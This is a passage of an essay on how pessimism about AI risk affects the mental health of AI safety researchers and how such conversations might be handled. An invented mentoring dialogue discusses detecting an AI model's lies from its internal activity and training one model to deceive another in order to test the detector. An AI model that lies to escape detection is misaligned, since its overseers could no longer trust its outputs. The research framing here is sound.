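None of these surveys reports a comparison of people who do similar jobs but have different p(doom)s, which would test whether expecting a catastrophe makes people miserable. The indirect evidence suggests that the link is weaker than one might expect. For example, the AE Studio survey included a group of very optimistic leaders, even though their field generally thought itself off track.

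Greenberg suggests why the link might be weak. He thinks that at least 97% of the time, a person who checks a stressful news story is only reminded of a danger she already knew about. The figure is a guess, but the idea fits ordinary experience. People who are certain they will die one day don't feel equally afraid at every moment. If distress depends on both a person's forecast and how often she thinks about it, a gloomy conversation at lunch could upset her without changing her mind.

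A comparison with other ambitious young people would show whether distress in AI safety is unusual. In an EA Forum discussion of Greenberg's results, one commenter used a language model to look for comparable figures for early-career academics.

| Difficulty | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% | 78% of PhD students ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
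| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% of Australian PhD students had frequent imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% | 39% of postdocs reported symptoms of an anxiety disorder |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 26.5% of postdocs reported symptoms of a depressive disorder |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of doctoral researchers in Berlin were severely or very severely lonely, during the pandemic |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving over work-related mental health concerns |

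The commenter concluded that AI safety may not be unusually bad for people. He thought the idea that researchers suffer because they grapple with extinction was partly true, but also flattering. A less glamorous explanation is that the field has long hours, weak boundaries, perfectionism and competition for status, like many other fields that attract clever young people.

The table supports only weak conclusions, because hardly any row compares equivalent measures. Ticking "anxiety or worry" on a list indicates much less than reporting the symptoms of a disorder. The choice of study matters too, as a separate analysis that pooled several studies found clinically significant anxiety in only 17% of PhD students. If anything, the clinical measures make academics look worse off, since about a quarter reported symptoms of depression, while very few of Greenberg's respondents seemed to have a disorder.

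Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. Academia is notorious for low pay, insecure jobs and an oversupply of PhDs, while AI safety is comparatively well funded. If people in AI safety are just as distressed without those pressures, something else must be distressing them, and catastrophic risk is the obvious candidate. The argument is sound only if AI safety jobs really are more secure.

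The first commenter replied that many of them are not, and gave some numbers:

- One estimate from 2025 put the staff of organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, which is probably an undercount.
- People who run training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026. Many of these are short or part-time.
- Of 647 people who had completed one of nine such fellowships, 21.5% had done another at some point.
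- MATS, a well-known training programme, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and more recently only 4–7%.

A fellowship may last 9 to 12 weeks, or three to five months, after which the fellow has to apply for something else. Postdocs are insecure too, but their contracts generally run for a year or more. MATS followed one group of 18 people for five months after their funding extension ended and found that three of them (17%) were unemployed. The group is small, and the number of places can't be compared directly with the number of staff because one person can fill several places in a year. Still, these figures undermine the claim that AI safety lacks the ordinary causes of academic misery.

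Working conditions probably explain a large part of the distress, since the people in Australia and New Zealand complained most about jobs and mentors, and the institute's staff complained about their timetable. These conditions may also make a grim outlook harder to bear. A manager who had worked closely with people across the field suggested that burnout could be high even among those who don't work the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to stop. An alignment researcher who leaves a paper unfinished on Friday may feel that she has let people die, while an academic may only feel lazy.

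A survey could begin to separate these causes by recording each person's type of contract and p(doom). Permanent staff with a high p(doom) should be more distressed than fellows on three-month stipends with a low one if distress comes mainly from the forecast, and less distressed if it comes mainly from job insecurity. People choose their jobs and beliefs partly by temperament, so the result would not be conclusive, but it would be better evidence than a comparison of the whole field with academia.

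Even that survey would not isolate the effect of conversations, and no existing survey does. None of the published results show how often colleagues told respondents that the situation was hopeless, or how respondents felt before and after. A person can also reach a high p(doom) by reading alone, and a depressed person may seek out gloomy company. Many of Greenberg's respondents who had tried talking to friends and family about their difficulties named it as one of the things that helped most, which is one reason not to treat talk about distress as harmful in itself.

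### Bad news from strangers

Researchers in other fields have run experiments on how people respond to bad news. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a study of climate messages with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each person to one of 11 short interventions or a control group, with about 5,000 people per group. One intervention aimed to provoke negative emotions by describing the frightening consequences of climate change. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share climate information on social media. They also gave participants a tedious number-checking task that earned real trees for a planting charity.

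The frightening material increased sharing by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. Effects on attitudes were much smaller. The largest were a 2.3% rise in belief, from making climate change feel closer to home, and a 2.6% rise in policy support, from having people write a letter to a member of a future generation. No intervention increased how much of the tedious task people did, and several reduced it.

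The result about sharing probably applies to AI too, which would help explain why a resignation letter or a post about doom spreads so widely. It would also worsen the problem of repetition, because if gloomy claims spread more readily than others, a newcomer will hear them from more people than the evidence warrants.

The result about effort is more relevant to working researchers, who do a lot of tedious checking. It doesn't support the hope that frightening people makes them work harder. But it also doesn't show that despair makes colleagues give up, because the frightening material described how bad climate change could be, not how little anyone could do about it. Participants also read it only once, it came from strangers, and the researchers measured their reactions almost immediately. By contrast, a despairing remark from a respected colleague is about the listener's own work, and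 she may hear it every week.

### Friends who go over the same problem

Psychologists have studied "co-rumination", in which friends discuss their problems at length, go over them repeatedly, speculate about what might go wrong and dwell on how bad they feel. Amanda Rose, who introduced the term in 2002, gave questionnaires to 608 schoolchildren. Those who co-ruminated more had closer friendships, but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety.

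A single questionnaire can't show whether co-rumination or distress came first, so Rose and two colleagues followed 813 schoolchildren for six months in a study published in 2007. Among girls, co-rumination at the start predicted both closer friendships and more symptoms of depression and anxiety later. Among boys, it predicted only closer friendships. Children who began with more symptoms also went on to co-ruminate more, so distress and co-rumination can reinforce each other.

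Adults show a related short-term reaction. In a small laboratory study published in 2008 by Jennifer Byrd-Craven and colleagues, young women talked through problems with a close friend. Those who dwelt more on their negative feelings had a larger rise in cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress. However, a rise in cortisol after one conversation is very different from burnout.

The finding about friendship may be the most useful one for AI safety, because it suggests why people might continue a habit that makes them feel worse. Two researchers who spend every Thursday evening agreeing that nothing will work may become good friends through it, and each may feel that only the other understands. If either of them asked whether the evenings were good for them, they would notice the closeness more easily than a gradual increase in anxiety.

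But the research is mainly about children and teenagers discussing personal problems, such as quarrels with friends. Researchers who discuss AI are talking about a public problem, and sometimes they have to return to it many times because it remains unsolved. Two people who spend four evenings on why an oversight method fails are doing their job if they understand the failure better by the end. The studies are about conversations that go in circles, so they lend little support to the idea that people should avoid giving an honest estimate once, with reasons, or telling a colleague that her plan has a flaw.

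### Patients who hear their prognosis

Doctors have long argued about whether honesty takes away a patient's hope, and cancer researchers have collected a good deal of evidence. In 2008 Alexi Wright and colleagues reported on 332 American patients with advanced cancer, 37% of whom remembered discussing their wishes for end-of-life care with a doctor. Of the patients who remembered a discussion, 8.3% had major depression, compared with 5.8% of those who did not. After adjustment for other differences between the groups, chance could easily explain this gap. Patients who remembered a discussion were less likely to spend their last week in intensive care.

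This is encouraging for candour but less conclusive than it sounds. The study had so few depressed patients that its results were consistent with the discussion halving the odds of depression or tripling them. Doctors may also have chosen to talk to the patients who seemed most able to cope.

In a 2015 study of 590 patients with advanced cancer, Andrea Enzinger and colleagues asked more directly about prognosis. Although 71% wanted to know their life expectancy, only about 18% remembered a doctor giving them an estimate. Patients who remembered one were much more realistic about how long they would live, with a median guess of 12 months, against 48 months among the rest. Those who remembered an estimate were no more sad or anxious than the others, and their relationship with the doctor was no worse.

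Neither of these studies randomly assigned patients to hear the bad news, which would be hard to justify with real patients. In an experiment published in 2013, Liesbeth van Vliet and colleagues avoided this problem by filming actors in a consultation about incurable breast cancer. The versions of the video differed in how explicitly the doctor described the prognosis and how firmly she promised not to abandon the patient. The viewers, 51 breast cancer survivors and 53 healthy women, imagined themselves as the patient. Explicit information and the promise of continued care each reduced their anxiety and uncertainty. Watching an actor is much less painful than hearing the news oneself, but the experiment shows that a clear statement can be easier to bear than a vague one.

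Greenberg uses the same comparison in his advice. For a patient who will probably die but can improve her chances, he thinks the healthiest attitude is to accept that she may die while doing everything she can to prevent it. The comparison fits a researcher who already suspects that the outlook is bad well. Such a researcher may be like the patients who guessed four years, or the viewers who found vagueness worse than the facts.

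A doctor, though, has seen what happened to thousands of similar patients, so a patient who hears "about a year" can put some trust in the number. No such record exists for civilisations building advanced AI. A student who hears "about 5%" is getting one person's judgment, and another expert may tell her 95% the next day.

A cancer patient's mood also has little effect on how the cancer responds to treatment, whereas AI safety researchers are supposed to solve the problem themselves, and their mood could affect how well they work. A better comparison would be a surgeon who learns that her operation has a 5% chance of success. She needs the figure to decide whether to operate, but her patient could be harmed if it makes her careless. The cancer studies show that people can hear terrible news without becoming more distressed, but they did not measure whether those people could still do difficult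 work for ten years.

### Measuring the effect directly

A training programme for new alignment researchers would be a good place to find out, because these programmes pair newcomers with experienced mentors, some of whom are very pessimistic. An experimenter could recruit mentors who sincerely think that survival is unlikely and assign them at random to one of three versions of an early conversation. In all three, the mentor honestly criticises the student's research plan. In the first version he stops there. In the second he adds his p(doom) and his reasons for it. In the third he adds both of these and also says how he feels, for example that he often can't see the point of coming in.

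The design separates criticism of a plan, a pessimistic estimate and despair, which people in this dispute often confuse. If the estimate causes the harm, students who hear it should do worse than those who hear only the criticism, even when the mentor speaks calmly. If despair causes the harm, students should do worse only when the mentor expresses it.

No mentor would have to lie. Students would agree in advance to a study of mentoring, and mentors would answer truthfully if asked for their estimate. Everyone could hear the estimate and the reasons for it at the end. All the students of one mentor should have the same version of the conversation, because otherwise those in the plan-criticism group would hear the rest from other students.

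The experimenter would measure distress with a standard questionnaire before the conversation and one week, six months and a year after it. She would also record each student's p(doom), hours worked and applications submitted. At six months she could ask students to explain why their estimates had changed, to distinguish those who learned something, and can give the mentor's reasons and say which ones they doubt, from those who deferred to him and remember only his number.

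Not every departure from the field should count as harm. If a student drops a worthless project to campaign for a pause in AI development, her mentor may have done the right thing. Judges who don't know which conversation a student had could rate the quality of what she did next, in research or elsewhere. They would disagree about some cases, especially if their views about AI differed, so the panel should include optimists and pessimists.

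The necessary size depends on how large the effect is. Using the common standard of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, approximate sample sizes for comparing two versions are:

| Effect to detect | Students per version |
|---|---|
| Share still in the field falls from 90% to 70% | 60 |
| Share still in the field falls from 90% to 85% | 680 |
| Distress rises by a fifth of a standard deviation | 390 |

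These figures hold only if students' results are independent, but students of the same mentor will tend to have similar results. With five students per mentor and a correlation of 0.05 between their results, the sample has to be 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.2 times as large. That raises 390 to about 470 per version, or roughly 1,400 students in all. A single programme with 100 students could detect only a very large effect. A joint study would need more than half of the 2,000 to 2,500 research places expected in 2026, which is a lot to ask of organisations that compete for the same students.

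A diary study would be cheaper. A hundred researchers could spend two minutes every evening for two months recording whether anyone had told them the situation was hopeless, how they felt and how much they had worked. The analyst would compare each person's days after such a conversation with their other days, so that differences in temperament, contract or long-standing beliefs could not explain the result. A bad mood might still prompt the conversation, so the diary should also record how people felt that morning.

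## Rules proposed for such conversations

Until somebody runs such a study, rules for these conversations have to rest on experience and argument. Most of the proposed rules began as complaints about a particular conversation or as advice in a comment thread. Each would prevent some harm, but some would also make it harder for pessimists to say what they believe.

### Saying exactly what is hopeless

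A pessimist can prevent much confusion by saying whether he is giving an estimate, criticising a plan, describing his mood or advising someone to stop. Several people have proposed versions of this rule. The LessWrong post *Fighting without hope* separates how likely a plan is to work, how a person feels about it and how much effort she puts in. Bob, a character in the post, gives his plan less than a 10% chance but feels good about it because he is proud of taking on something so hard. A commenter elsewhere on the site complained that "pessimist" can mean either someone who thinks doom is likely or someone who is despondent. Because cheerfulness is a good trait, people who confuse the two start to treat a low p(doom) as a virtue.

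Following this rule takes a few seconds and doesn't require anyone to be less candid. But people often don't know which of the four they mean. A researcher who has slept badly for a month may sincerely give a forecast that mostly reflects his mood. Having to label it as a forecast might at least make him question whether it is one.

Violet Hour, who writes on the EA Forum, noticed a related ambiguity in what pessimists often say, that it would be a huge relief to be wrong. They would presumably welcome news that things had turned out better than anyone could have known, since their judgment would still look sound. It is less clear that they would welcome proof that their forecast was unreasonable when they made it. A student who takes the remark literally and criticises the reasoning may find the criticism unwelcome, so a speaker who wants it should ask for it.

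Thomas Kwa's complaints about a year at MIRI imply another rule, that people should give reasons for their verdicts. A listener who hears only the verdict can do little except defer to it or ignore it. Kwa belonged to a small team of junior researchers whom Nate Soares loosely mentored. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a dialogue with two interviewers who post as Bird Concept and Raemon, he says that Soares and Yudkowsky state surprising claims about alignment as if they were obvious and don't really explain them.

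Kwa also describes how useful reasons can be. Late in the project, an outside researcher explained several problems with the team's work. The main one was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists to leave many easy discoveries. Kwa says he would have quit sooner if he had heard this earlier.

This rule requires more candour, which some people can't offer. Soares kept most of his detailed thinking from the team because he believed it was close to ideas that could speed up AI development. Experienced researchers also have hunches they can't explain, and a strict rule would stop them from sharing these. "I have a bad feeling about this and can't say why" is still worth hearing, because the speaker has admitted how little support it has.

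The researchers who resented Yudkowsky's remark about "mostly fake" work were in effect asking for criticism of particular plans rather than the whole field. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, gives a reason for this that doesn't depend on hurt feelings. He thinks the evidence doesn't make it reasonable to believe that technical progress on alignment is hopeless. A critic may quickly find the flaw in one plan, but a claim about every plan is harder to support because it has to cover ideas nobody has had yet.

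Someone who does believe the field will fail has to be much less candid, because he must keep quiet about the most important thing he thinks. Some flaws also affect many plans at once. In *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience*, a long argument about Soares's manner, one commenter imagines two researchers, Newt and Tam, in an exchange like those Wentworth described. Tam wants to fix her proposal one flaw at a time, Newt asks to skip ahead to the general problem, and Tam feels dismissed. The commenter thinks Newt could have been more graceful, for instance by explaining that he had been through many conversations like this one.

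If Newt may criticise only the proposal in front of him, Tam could go on patching it for months. A better rule would be that Newt's claim must be no broader than his argument. He could then say that one problem defeats every plan of a certain kind, provided he can describe the kind.

### Choosing the moment

Raising the subject uninvited harms people who came for a drink by drawing them into a conversation about extinction that they don't want. In *I don't want to talk about AI*, Kirsten explains why someone might not want it. She tries to be intellectually honest, but she thinks that only works if she could tolerate every conclusion she might reach. If she studied AI safety and decided that the world would end in ten years, she would be miserable and perhaps unable to help. She also doubts that deciding the danger was unimportant would do her much good. On New Year's Eve, she planned to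 tell anyone who asked that she had never really thought about it, and to offer them another drink.

One commenter suggested she say, more politely, that AI isn't her specialism, that she finds it distressing, and that she is working on something else. Another disagreed with the whole approach, arguing that public concern about AI was growing, so she would end up in these conversations anyway and might as well know something. That prediction was reasonable, but it doesn't follow that she should start at a party.

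In *What do I tell the people who I know*, somebody frightened by AI asks whether it is wrong to "doom speak to strangers", and whether to claim to be only "mildly concerned". The discussion includes advice to let the other person talk first and wait until they ask, because people who have just been listened to are less guarded against new ideas ("the normal memetic filters are lowered"). Used this way, waiting is a sales technique rather than a courtesy, which would require the speaker to be content never to be asked.

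The drawback of waiting to be asked is that the people who have heard least about AI are the least likely to ask. A speaker can reduce this problem by answering honestly whenever someone does ask, even in passing. If he is terrified, "mildly concerned" is a lie, but he can truthfully say "Very worried, but I'd rather not spoil the wedding", which leaves the other person free to come back to it. Children are a harder case, and age alone appears to be a poor guide. One LessWrong commenter felt unable to raise the subject around young children, but had a 14-year-old brother who had read Yudkowsky and Soares's book and seemed untroubled by it.

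A member of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, has written about the related problem of starting an argument and then walking away. He works in technical AI safety and is tired of debating it. When a stranger on a plane asks about his job, he talks vaguely about stopping untrusted AI systems from misbehaving. He leaves out that by misbehaving he means killing everyone, and that preventing this may be impossible. It seems rude to him to announce that everyone will die and then decline to discuss it. Doing so can also waste the time of people who write careful replies and get no answer.

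He thinks the obligation to reply depends on the setting. Somebody who makes a bold claim over a drink should answer questions about it. A conference speaker owes some effort, but no more for a large audience than for a small one, and anyone asking for money has to be especially open to debate. He thinks an author on a forum with voting owes very little, because readers can judge an unanswered criticism for themselves. He is also glad to leave the discussion to newer members who still enjoy it.

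He admits that his vagueness misrepresents what he thinks. A strict version of the rule would also favour people with free time over people with knowledge, since a busy expert could never say anything alarming. Pointing the listener to a good book or essay solves most of this, because the expert has then stated his belief and the listener can examine the reasons without him.

### New ideas and new people

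Elizabeth, who blogs at Aceso Under Glass, wanted her analytical friends to stop destroying her ideas before she had finished developing them. In *Butterfly Ideas* she compares this to showing someone a butterfly to demonstrate flight, and having him crush it and conclude from its wings that butterflies can't fly. She proposes announcing that something is a butterfly idea, both to ask for encouragement and to reassure her friends that helping her explore the idea won't commit them to agreeing with it.

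A blogger who works on AI safety proposes that people handle pessimism by alternating between two modes. In "butterfly mode" they only add ideas and hold back objections such as "governments will never agree", and in "pruning mode" they look for problems. Before criticising an idea, a listener asks whether it is ready for criticism, and the person who raised it can suggest a time later in the week. He notes that nobody has tested whether this works.

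The rule is meant to keep people from losing motivation and from dropping ideas that might have survived with some work. The drawback is that a listener who sees a fatal flaw has to keep quiet about it for a while. Elizabeth describes being in that position. A friend had an idea that would have required a lot from her, and she began arguing until the friend told her to stop. They then discussed what the friend was hoping for. Within a week all of Elizabeth's objections had proved correct and they dropped the idea, but she had learned a lot about her friend. She says it was worth the effort only because they were so close, and that with anyone else it would have been fine to wish them luck and get on with her day.

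A commenter in another LessWrong argument rejected the premise, maintaining that thoughts improve when people attack them intelligently, not when people nurture them. There is some support for this view in an experiment published in 2004, in which Charlan Nemeth and colleagues asked groups in the United States and France for ways to reduce traffic congestion. Groups told to debate and criticise came up with at least as many ideas as groups told to hold back criticism. But those groups had permission to argue and nothing personal at stake, unlike a student whose adviser thinks every project is doomed. Sheltering an idea from criticism for a few days seems harmless as long as both people agree on when that ends, but doing so for three months would be unkind if the adviser knew on the first day why the idea fails.

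Newcomers are most likely to be discouraged, and Andrew Critch's *Intergenerational trauma impeding cooperative existential safety efforts* is partly an appeal to veterans to take more care with them. In Kwa's example, Soares became visibly distressed and sad when he thought the team had misunderstood something, and Kwa believes this taught them to disagree with him less. Kwa had several disagreements with Soares's worldview and thought he could have been persuaded on some of them. He was afraid to raise them all, and expected Soares to stop talking to him out of despair if he did.

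Soares described his own manner similarly. He thought an onlooker would have seen him looking pained, speaking quietly and struggling for words, and he said the conversations had caused him despair. Kwa did not resent him much, and blamed the disappointing year partly on the team's inexperience. Soares didn't have to say anything hopeless to have this effect. The example also shows that despair can make a conversation less candid, since junior people keep their objections to themselves.

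Alex Turner, who said a harsher conversation with Soares "punctured my excitement for doing alignment theory", proposed that anyone whose style is unusually rough should at least warn people beforehand and help them leave if the conversation becomes too much. Otherwise, they should accept that people will think less of them, as they usually do of someone rude. He concedes in *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience* that many people, including him, are bad at leaving once a conversation starts to hurt.

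Soares doubted that warnings work. He didn't expect two people who had asked him a technical question at a whiteboard to withdraw the question because he warned them that they might be exposed to his frustration or despair. His experience with Vivek Hebbar, who was on Kwa's team, partly supports this. Soares was fairly sure he had given Hebbar a long list of reasons why working with him might be unpleasant, but Hebbar remembered this so faintly that he wasn't certain it had happened. MIRI's research manager later announced internal reforms and said that staff should not have to take part in interactions they don't consent to. This puts some of the responsibility on the organisation, which is sensible because a junior person can't easily walk out on a famous person.

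Scammell and DivineMango (2022) warn in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* that these conversations can make existing mental health conditions worse. They also quote advice from the researcher Katja Grace to meet other people's concerns, especially about risks, with kindness and curiosity instead of laughter. Grace had in mind people who fear looking silly for being worried, so her rule protects pessimists as much as it protects the people they might upset.

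Taking care with newcomers can easily turn into withholding the truth from them, and they especially need it because most of their career decisions are still ahead. A mentor who gives a student an estimate of 30% and his colleagues 10% has deceived the person with the most to lose. He can take care over when and how he explains his estimate without changing the number.

### Advice to stop, and talk of enemies

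Critics who think pessimism discourages action would presumably want pessimists not to tell others to give up. For example, someone with a one in twenty chance of helping may abandon the work because a respected colleague told her to, and he may not have considered what she would do instead.

*Burnout, depression, and AI safety*, a post on the EA Forum, advises readers to assess rationally how likely their work is to help and to stop if the chance is too small. This looks like the opposite advice, but the post leaves the assessment to the person doing the work, who knows her other options and what she would lose by leaving. A colleague can help her by saying what he thinks of the project and what he would do in her place.

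A complete ban on such advice would go too far, because some projects are worthless and a few make things worse. If a student is about to publish something that would mainly help companies build more powerful systems, a friend should ask her not to. The useful distinction is between telling her to stop a project and telling her to stop trying. An adviser who wants her to stop a project should also say what he thinks would be better, since low odds of success don't by themselves show that she should stop.

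The rule against feeding hostility would protect people's willingness to cooperate. It can cover the names people give to groups as well as attacks on character. On LessWrong, a critic of the arguments for pessimism described herself and her allies as the "Optimist community". A commenter asked her not to turn a disagreement into tribes, and pointed out that many people in the supposedly pessimistic circles held middling views. For example, Paul Christiano had put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe at 10–20%, and Scott Alexander's estimate was about 33%.

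Someone replied that he was playing dumb, since the circles were pessimistic whether or not he used the word. Banning group names would hide something useful, because a newcomer who realises that her five gloomy colleagues all belong to one circle is less likely to treat their views as independent evidence. But describing a group by what its members believe is usually enough to show this, and a team name adds little information while encouraging loyalty to the group.

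### An invented conversation

In this invented example, Leila, a first-year researcher, wants to collect examples of an AI model lying and use them to train a detector that recognises lies from the model's internal activity. Tom has worked on alignment for fifteen years. He thinks her project has a one in twenty chance of working on systems smarter than people, and that the whole field has a one in ten chance of solving alignment in time. He has been low for months and sometimes wishes he were travelling, but he does not think Leila should quit.

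In the careless version, Leila describes her project over lunch and asks Tom what he thinks. "It won't work," he says. "Nothing in this field works. We're all just filling time until the end. At your age I'd go travelling."

In the other version, Tom first asks whether she wants to hear about problems or is still working the idea out. She wants the problems. "I don't think it will catch the lies that matter," he says. "You can only train it on lies we've already spotted, so it learns what a spotted lie looks like. A system cleverer than us could lie in ways nobody has labelled. I'd give it a one in twenty chance of working on a system like that. Any detector that learns from labelled lies has the same problem, so more examples won't fix it."

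Tom then says he has a gloomy view of the whole field, which might matter when Leila decides what to do next year, and asks if she wants to hear it now, later or not at all. She says now. "There's one chance in ten that anybody solves this in time," he tells her. "I think companies will build systems they can't check before anyone learns how to check them. People I respect are much more hopeful, and you should ask them why. I've also been low about it, and some days I'd rather be travelling, but I'm not telling you to stop. Try your detector on a kind of lie it has never seen. I'd like to know what happens. And if I'm wrong about the labels, tell me, even if I should have noticed years ago."

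| What Tom believes | Careless version | Careful version |
|---|---|---|
| The project will probably fail | "It won't work" | One chance in twenty, with the reason |
| The field will probably fail | "Nothing in this field works" | One chance in ten, with the reason |
| His own mood is bad | "Filling time until the end" | He has been low |
| He sometimes wants to leave | Sounds like advice to her | A remark about himself |
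| Leila should carry on | Missing, and she will infer the opposite | He says so and suggests a test |

The careful version contains every belief in the table, and Tom has not raised either estimate to spare Leila. He is more candid here than in the careless version, which left her unable to tell whether he meant 10% or zero. His remark about his mood is the part most likely to weaken the message, because she may use it to discount the rest. If he thinks his mood has not affected his estimate, he should tell her that too.

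If Leila had answered "not at all", she would have left without hearing the one-in-ten figure. But she would have known that Tom's view was gloomy and could affect her plans, so leaving it there would have been her choice. The careful version also takes Tom more than a minute, instead of about ten seconds, at a time when he would rather be somewhere else.

### The case against etiquette

Someone has to decide when a speaker has broken a rule of this kind. *Appeal to Consequence, Value Tensions, And Robust Organizations* is partly a dialogue about this problem. Jill wants a space where people enjoy intellectual discussions. John objects that under her rules anyone can silence anything by saying they don't like it. Jill promises to have a serious talk with anyone who uses the rules to suppress good arguments. John answers that this is worse, because one person would then control what everyone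 else may discuss.

This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. A commenter in the argument about Soares feared "a dystopia of psychological warfare masquerading as kindness", in which people compete to suppress views they dislike by taking offence, and are sincerely hurt when they do. People whose careers depend on a research programme will feel real pain when someone explains why it can't work. Another commenter made a similar point about a rule that people should rarely feel dismissed. If you question whether someone's work is making progress on the problem she has arranged her life around, she may well feel dismissed, even if what you say is true and useful. Once people are allowed to discuss tone, an uncomfortable listener will also be tempted to discuss it instead of the argument, because it is easier.

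The burden of these rules also falls mainly on pessimists. An optimist can say at dinner that AI will probably be fine, and nobody expects him to ask permission first or stay to answer every objection. A pessimist has to choose the right moment, label his statement, give reasons, allow for newcomers and leave time for questions. He is often tired or frightened, which makes this harder.

If following the rules takes too much effort, some pessimists will keep quiet, and others will underestimate how many there are. Suppose that 40 of 100 researchers expect the field to fail, and that half of the 40 keep quiet while the other 60 researchers speak freely. A newcomer who listens to everyone who speaks will hear 20 pessimists among 80 voices, or 25%, and will be misled about the true figure of 40% even if everyone has been polite. The silent pessimists hear the same thing and conclude that their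 view is more unusual than it is, which gives them another reason not to mention it.

This is a strong objection, but it doesn't fully account for how much bluntness can hide. Kwa's team kept some disagreements with their mentor to themselves, so he was getting a false picture too. Turner also said he was not asking for subtle mastery, only that people not be overtly rude and aggressive to someone who hasn't agreed to it. One commenter pointed out that academics often think each other's work hopeless, say so, and part on good terms. Soares replied that this is possible when two people already share a lot of background and expect the conversation to get somewhere, but that he finds it much harder without that hope. Some pessimists have lost hope in the conversation as well as in the field, which may be the best explanation of why pessimists in particular struggle with etiquette.

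The objection applies much more to some of the rules than to others. Giving reasons, saying which kind of statement one is making and claiming only what the argument supports all give the listener more information. Optimists can follow these rules just as easily, and "it'll be fine" needs reasons as much as "we're doomed" does. The rules about timing, newcomers and hostility can keep information from people, so they are safer as habits that speakers choose than as standards that listeners enforce. An offended listener can fairly ask for an apology, but she still has to answer the argument.

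### What doctors learn

Doctors have had formal training in giving bad news for decades. In 2000, Walter Baile and colleagues published SPIKES, a six-step protocol for giving bad news to cancer patients, and medical schools in many countries now teach it.

- Setting: find a private room, sit down, and prevent interruptions.
- Perception: ask what the patient already understands about the illness.
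- Invitation: find out how much the patient wants to know.
- Knowledge: warn that bad news is coming, then give it in plain words and small pieces, checking that the patient follows.
- Emotions: notice the reaction, name it, and respond with sympathy before going on.
- Strategy and summary: agree on what to do next.

Much of this matches what people on the forums worked out for themselves. When Tom asked whether Leila wanted his view of the field, he was taking the invitation step, and his question, like a doctor's, revealed that the news was bad. Baile and colleagues also tell doctors not to say that nothing more can be done, which is close to the rule against telling others to give up. They point out that this statement is seldom true, since a doctor can still relieve pain when a cure is impossible.

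The perception step is a useful addition. Tom should have asked Leila what she already thought, because the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey overestimated their colleagues' pessimism. If she had assumed that everyone senior put the odds of a good outcome at one in a hundred, his estimate of one in ten would have been good news.

The evidence for this kind of training is mixed. In a 2018 Cochrane review of trials with cancer care staff, Philippa Moore and colleagues found that training made staff more likely to show empathy and ask open questions, but found no clear evidence that patients were more satisfied. Mentors who learned the six steps might likewise sound kinder without measurably helping their students.

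The comparison also fails in more basic ways. Unlike a doctor, Tom expects to share Leila's fate, so he has his own feelings to manage while he attends to hers. In the strategy step, a doctor usually knows the available treatments and the patient chooses among them, but Leila may have to invent the treatment, and what she does next could change the odds Tom has just given her.

The most important difference is that Leila may know something Tom doesn't. The SPIKES protocol has no step for the patient to show that the prognosis is wrong, because patients rarely can, and doctors learn to recognise disbelief as a common reaction to shock. Suppose Leila answers that she can train a model to deceive another model, so that it lies in ways no person has labelled, and then test her detector on those lies. If Tom has learned only the protocol, he might gently tell her he can see this is hard to hear.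 He ought to ask how she would train the second model, and raise or lower his estimate of one in twenty depending on her answer.

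## Coping, support and reassurance for people with a grim view

Good manners would have spared Leila some confusion, but they wouldn't have changed Tom's estimate or his low mood. Several writers have tried to teach people like him to live with a grim belief. Therapists and peer groups offer support, and a few optimists argue that the mood itself is a mistake.

### Making room for the feeling

Nate Soares gave his advice in 2015 and 2016, years before the "Death with Dignity" post, in a long series of essays for people who motivate themselves with guilt. Part of the series teaches skills for living in a damaged world, in sequence. Readers first learn to look at a terrible possibility without flinching, then to choose the better of two bad options without protesting that there ought to be a good one. They also learn to stop their mood from tracking the state of the world. About 150,000 people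 die every day, so anyone whose mood depended on that would never be in a good mood. On this view, people who get bad news are only learning which world they were already living in. Later, readers learn to stop needing proof that their actions were good enough, to accept that they may lose, and to give up hoping for total victory, and any sorrow that remains can make them more determined.

Soares also warns against mistaking hopelessness for meaninglessness. He argues that people who despair over the world have noticed things in it worth saving, since nobody would despair over a dead, empty universe where nothing could be better. This is a good answer to "nothing matters", but people in despair more often say that nothing they do will help, and they can believe that even about something they love.

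One of the skills is to become unable to despair, yet he says his conversations with Thomas Kwa's team years later caused him despair. He kept working, so perhaps the skills help people keep working through despair more than they prevent it.

Ruby (2025), who helps run LessWrong, says more about the feelings themselves in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*. He compares his situation to having a loved one with a terminal illness, except that he and everyone else have it too. He once expected technology to let people live for thousands of years, but now he isn't sure his baby daughter will reach adolescence.

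Ruby's main rule is that people may change a painful feeling by correcting a mistaken belief or changing the world. They shouldn't persuade themselves of something false, or distract themselves so thoroughly that they get worse at dealing with the danger. Otherwise they should put up with the feeling. Ruby adapted this from Acceptance and Commitment Therapy and similar treatments, which teach patients to make room for painful feelings instead of fighting them. He accepts his grief without accepting that everybody should die. When he feels dread, he tries to pause before reacting, asks whether the reaction would help, and carries on with dinner or work while the dread is still there. He finds that it is more likely to fade if he doesn't fight it.

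Some evidence supports this. In 2018 Brett Ford and colleagues reported that people who habitually accept their unpleasant feelings felt less bad during a stressful laboratory task and in response to stress in daily life. But these were ordinary stresses, and the people already had the habit, so the study doesn't show how much a frightened researcher would gain by learning it.

Ruby's advice about attention is harder to defend. He thinks almost everyone spends too little time looking at the danger, so he would rather look too much than too little, even if it hurts him. But his private dread doesn't make anyone else pay attention, so other people's neglect gives him no reason to look longer than is useful to him. One commenter thought his approach resembled obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which someone keeps going over doom in the hope that one more insight will change how it feels.

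Ruby recommends exposure therapy to people who can think of nothing but doom. In this treatment, patients face what they fear without performing the ritual that usually relieves the fear. He would expose them to gloomy feelings, while the commenter suggested spending a few minutes in private arguing that the risk is close to zero. The commenter's version seems more suitable for people who think about doom all day, since they are hardly avoiding it.

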